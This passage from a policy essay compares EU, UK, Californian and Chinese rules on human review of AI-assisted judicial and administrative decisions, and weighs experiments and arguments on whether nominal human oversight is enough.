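The last row comes from an exemption in Article 6 for systems that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the decision. It covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. The supplier must document why its system qualifies. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks benefit applicants by risk would remain high-risk even if officials used it only to order their queue.

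Preparing a decision is hard to separate from influencing it. *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (Chen and Xu, 2026), a commentary on AI in the courts by two scholars at Nankai University in China, points out that sorting cases, ranking similar rulings and summarising evidence only look like support work. All three affect what a judge sees first and how the judge understands the case. A summary that leaves out a second doctor's letter could decide a disability claim without recommending anything. It shouldn't qualify for the exemption, even if the supplier calls it preparatory.

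The oversight duties don't apply yet. According to Chen and Xu, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, including those in courts. Until then, a European court can introduce a drafting tool without meeting Article 14, although data protection law already applies.

### The United Kingdom: verified outputs and "meaningful" involvement

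The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. The statement sets out a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judicial decisions but doesn't replace them. AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

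"Verify" is a stronger word than "sign" because it describes something the judge has to do. The statement follows pilots that examined how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need, and a steering group must assess each new tool or use before it can proceed. These steps are sensible, but neither Scottish Legal News nor Rose reports the pilots' results or describes a way to check whether a judge has verified an output. The main safeguard is the judge's own responsibility. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025), the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, had already stressed judges' personal responsibility for everything produced in their name when the judiciary updated its guidance in October 2025.

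Agencies and companies in the UK face a different test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations specifying when involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

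The new test explicitly measures the quality of the person's involvement, so the official with 60 refusals should find it harder to pass than a test that requires only that a person take part. But failing it now has milder consequences in many cases, because the Act allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as decisions on most disability claims would.

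### California: no delegation by arbitrators

California's SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the bill's official digest. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they tell the parties first. The bill passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and became law on 30 September 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026) notes that it wasn't urgency legislation, so it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027.

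The ban could affect the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which analyses the issues and drafts the award for a person to edit and sign. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that the bill as then proposed would make the tool "virtually unusable" in California. The association opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 574*.

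Whether the tool breaks the new law depends on what counts as making the decision. If analysing the evidence counts, the arbitrator has delegated that part before reading the draft. If the decision consists only of accepting or rejecting the analysis, the arbitrator may have delegated nothing. The bill's June version was clearer on this. It would have banned arbitrators from using AI to replace their own analysis of the facts, law and evidence, and from giving it any task that could influence their decisions. The committee thought that most of these clauses restated the basic ban, and the digest of the final law doesn't include them.

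The bill restricts judges less than arbitrators. The June version would have required judges to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The final version only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to check AI material and correct mistakes, and should consider disclosing its use. A California judge who uses Learned Hand's tool for work similar to an arbitrator's is therefore subject to this standard rather than the ban on delegation that applies to arbitrators.

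The rule for lawyers also changed. The June version prohibited them from filing any citation they hadn't "personally read and verified", but the final digest requires only that they have "personally verified" it. Reading is a specific act, and a judge can ask a lawyer whether they read a case. Verifying could mean reading the ruling or just checking that it exists, and that check wouldn't catch a real case cited for something the court never held.

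### China: AI assists and the judge answers

China's Supreme People's Court adopted its main rules on AI in 2022. Chen and Xu explain that under these rules an AI result can serve only as a reference, and judges must make the decision and bear ultimate responsibility. In its March 2026 work report, the Court repeated that AI's role is to assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

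This makes it difficult for a judge to blame the software for a mistake, and it may encourage some judges to check more carefully. But a judge can be fully responsible for a decision they barely read. Chen and Xu argue that human-led judging must not become a formal signature on a machine's conclusion. They say the judge should be able to understand the basis of an output, check the key facts and rules, and reject the system's suggestion when necessary. They would also require records of how people reviewed systems that affect someone's rights, and would evaluate those systems partly by whether people can find and correct the errors. These proposals go further than the Court's rules as Chen and Xu describe them.

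### Six rules compared

| Rule | What it requires | Does it test what the reviewer does? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | The decision must not be solely automated, unless an exception applies | Partly, because it matters how strongly people rely on the machine |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Reviewers must be able to understand, doubt and override the system | No, it covers their abilities and tools |
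| UK data protection law | Human involvement must be meaningful to avoid the rules on automated decisions | Yes, but the Act gives no measure |
| UK judicial position statement | The judge must review, verify and approve every output | It prescribes the acts, without a published way to confirm them |
| California's SB 574, for arbitrators | The arbitrator must not delegate any part of the decision-making process | Yes, but a breach would be hard to prove |
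| Chinese Supreme People's Court | AI may only assist, and the judge is responsible | Mostly no, it settles who answers for the result |

As written, all six require more than a signature, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Compliance with the stricter rules is also hard to prove, because judges and arbitrators normally deliberate in private. A losing party in California would see a signed award but might have no evidence of how long the arbitrator spent on it. A record of which documents the arbitrator opened would help, but the digest of SB 574 mentions no duty to keep one.

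### Human review and perceived fairness

Recent experiments suggest that public pressure may not expose nominal reviews. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, from an algorithm, or from a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

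The University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026) randomly assigned participants to these versions and also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly. Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than a human judge. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer did very little.

Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of only the first experiment, reported that Black participants also considered algorithms less fair than human judges, but by a smaller margin than White participants did. One possible explanation is that people who expect less fairness from human judges are less reassured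 when a judge joins the process. That expectation would be understandable in Virginia, where Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same risk score.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. Suppose a court can review each case for either 40 minutes or four. If the public considers both equally fair, the court can choose the shorter review and save a great deal of money without losing public trust. That choice would harm people whose cases contain errors, and many of them would never find out.

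The participants evaluated descriptions of other people's cases. Someone who has just lost their benefits might care much more about whether the official read the file. The experiments also measured perceptions and didn't test whether brief reviews are less accurate, but they do show that public acceptance is poor evidence that a review works.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges fairer if the AI held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. People saw human judges as fairer than AI judges largely because they believed humans were more accurate and considered cases more thoroughly. If that belief also explains why a brief human review reassures people, they are trusting the reviewer to be accurate and thorough when a brief review may not be.

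### The case for a human decision-maker

Some arguments for requiring a human decision-maker don't depend on accuracy. The first comes from the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). De Oliveira argues that a court's authority to bind people depends on giving reasons that address the particular case and that a human judge has written and can defend. De Oliveira considers statistical systems unable to supply such reasons, however accurate they are on average, because their outputs are based on correlations.

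This describes Virginia's sentencing score well, since 13 points for being under 30 is not a reason specific to one defendant. It fits a language model's draft less well, because the draft discusses the evidence in the case. Judges have also long adopted text written by clerks and lawyers, so authorship can't simply mean writing the words. It would be more workable to require that judges understand the reasons and be able to defend them without the draft. That would still exclude a judge who signs a draft without reading it.

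Accountability is another reason to require human review. A higher court can overrule a judge, a disciplinary body can investigate an official, and a parliament can question a minister, but none of them can punish a model. This argument weakens as the person's control over the decision shrinks. An official with one minute per file can be blamed for a wrong refusal they had no realistic chance to prevent, which is close to the blame-shifting that Green criticised.

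People also have an interest in being heard. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* considers the argument that AI should replace judges because it is more accurate and consistent and less biased. The paper replies that AI judging can challenge the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and can damage people's sense that the procedure is just. The experiments on perceived fairness weaken the second point, because even a token reviewer can restore that sense. The argument is stronger when it is about whether people are actually heard. An applicant who explains that the April payment was for unused holiday has been heard only if someone with the power to grant the claim considers the explanation.

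None of these arguments supports nominal review. A person who hasn't engaged with the case can't defend the reasons for the decision, has little real control over the result and hasn't heard anyone. So even a government that values human decisions for their own sake needs rules about what the reviewer must do.

### The case for judging oversight by its results

The opposing view is that a legal system should judge oversight by how many wrong decisions it prevents. A wrongly refused applicant is no better off if the official who missed the mistake read the file carefully. Reviewers can also follow rules about conduct without achieving the purpose of those rules. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, attorneys read the drafts, but their reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals.

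Measuring results could also help reviewers improve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in experiments on predicting reoffending, people were considerably less accurate when they got no immediate feedback. Judges and officials seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Telling them which planted errors they missed would provide some of that feedback.

Decisions are hardest to score in court, where contested questions of law often have no agreed right answer. A government that scored individual judges and acted on the scores could also threaten their independence, particularly in cases against the government. These objections are much weaker for benefit claims, where many mistakes concern a date, a payment or a missing letter. An agency can also publish results for a whole office without ranking its officials.

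A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the legal status of a review depend partly on its measured results. An agency would have to show, with planted errors or blind second readings, that its reviewers catch an agreed share of serious mistakes. If they didn't, the law would treat the agency's decisions as automated, even if officials had signed them. Applicants would then get the notice, explanation and right to a fresh human decision that automated decisions require. Whoever made the fresh decision would have to work without the model's draft, or they could miss the same mistakes.
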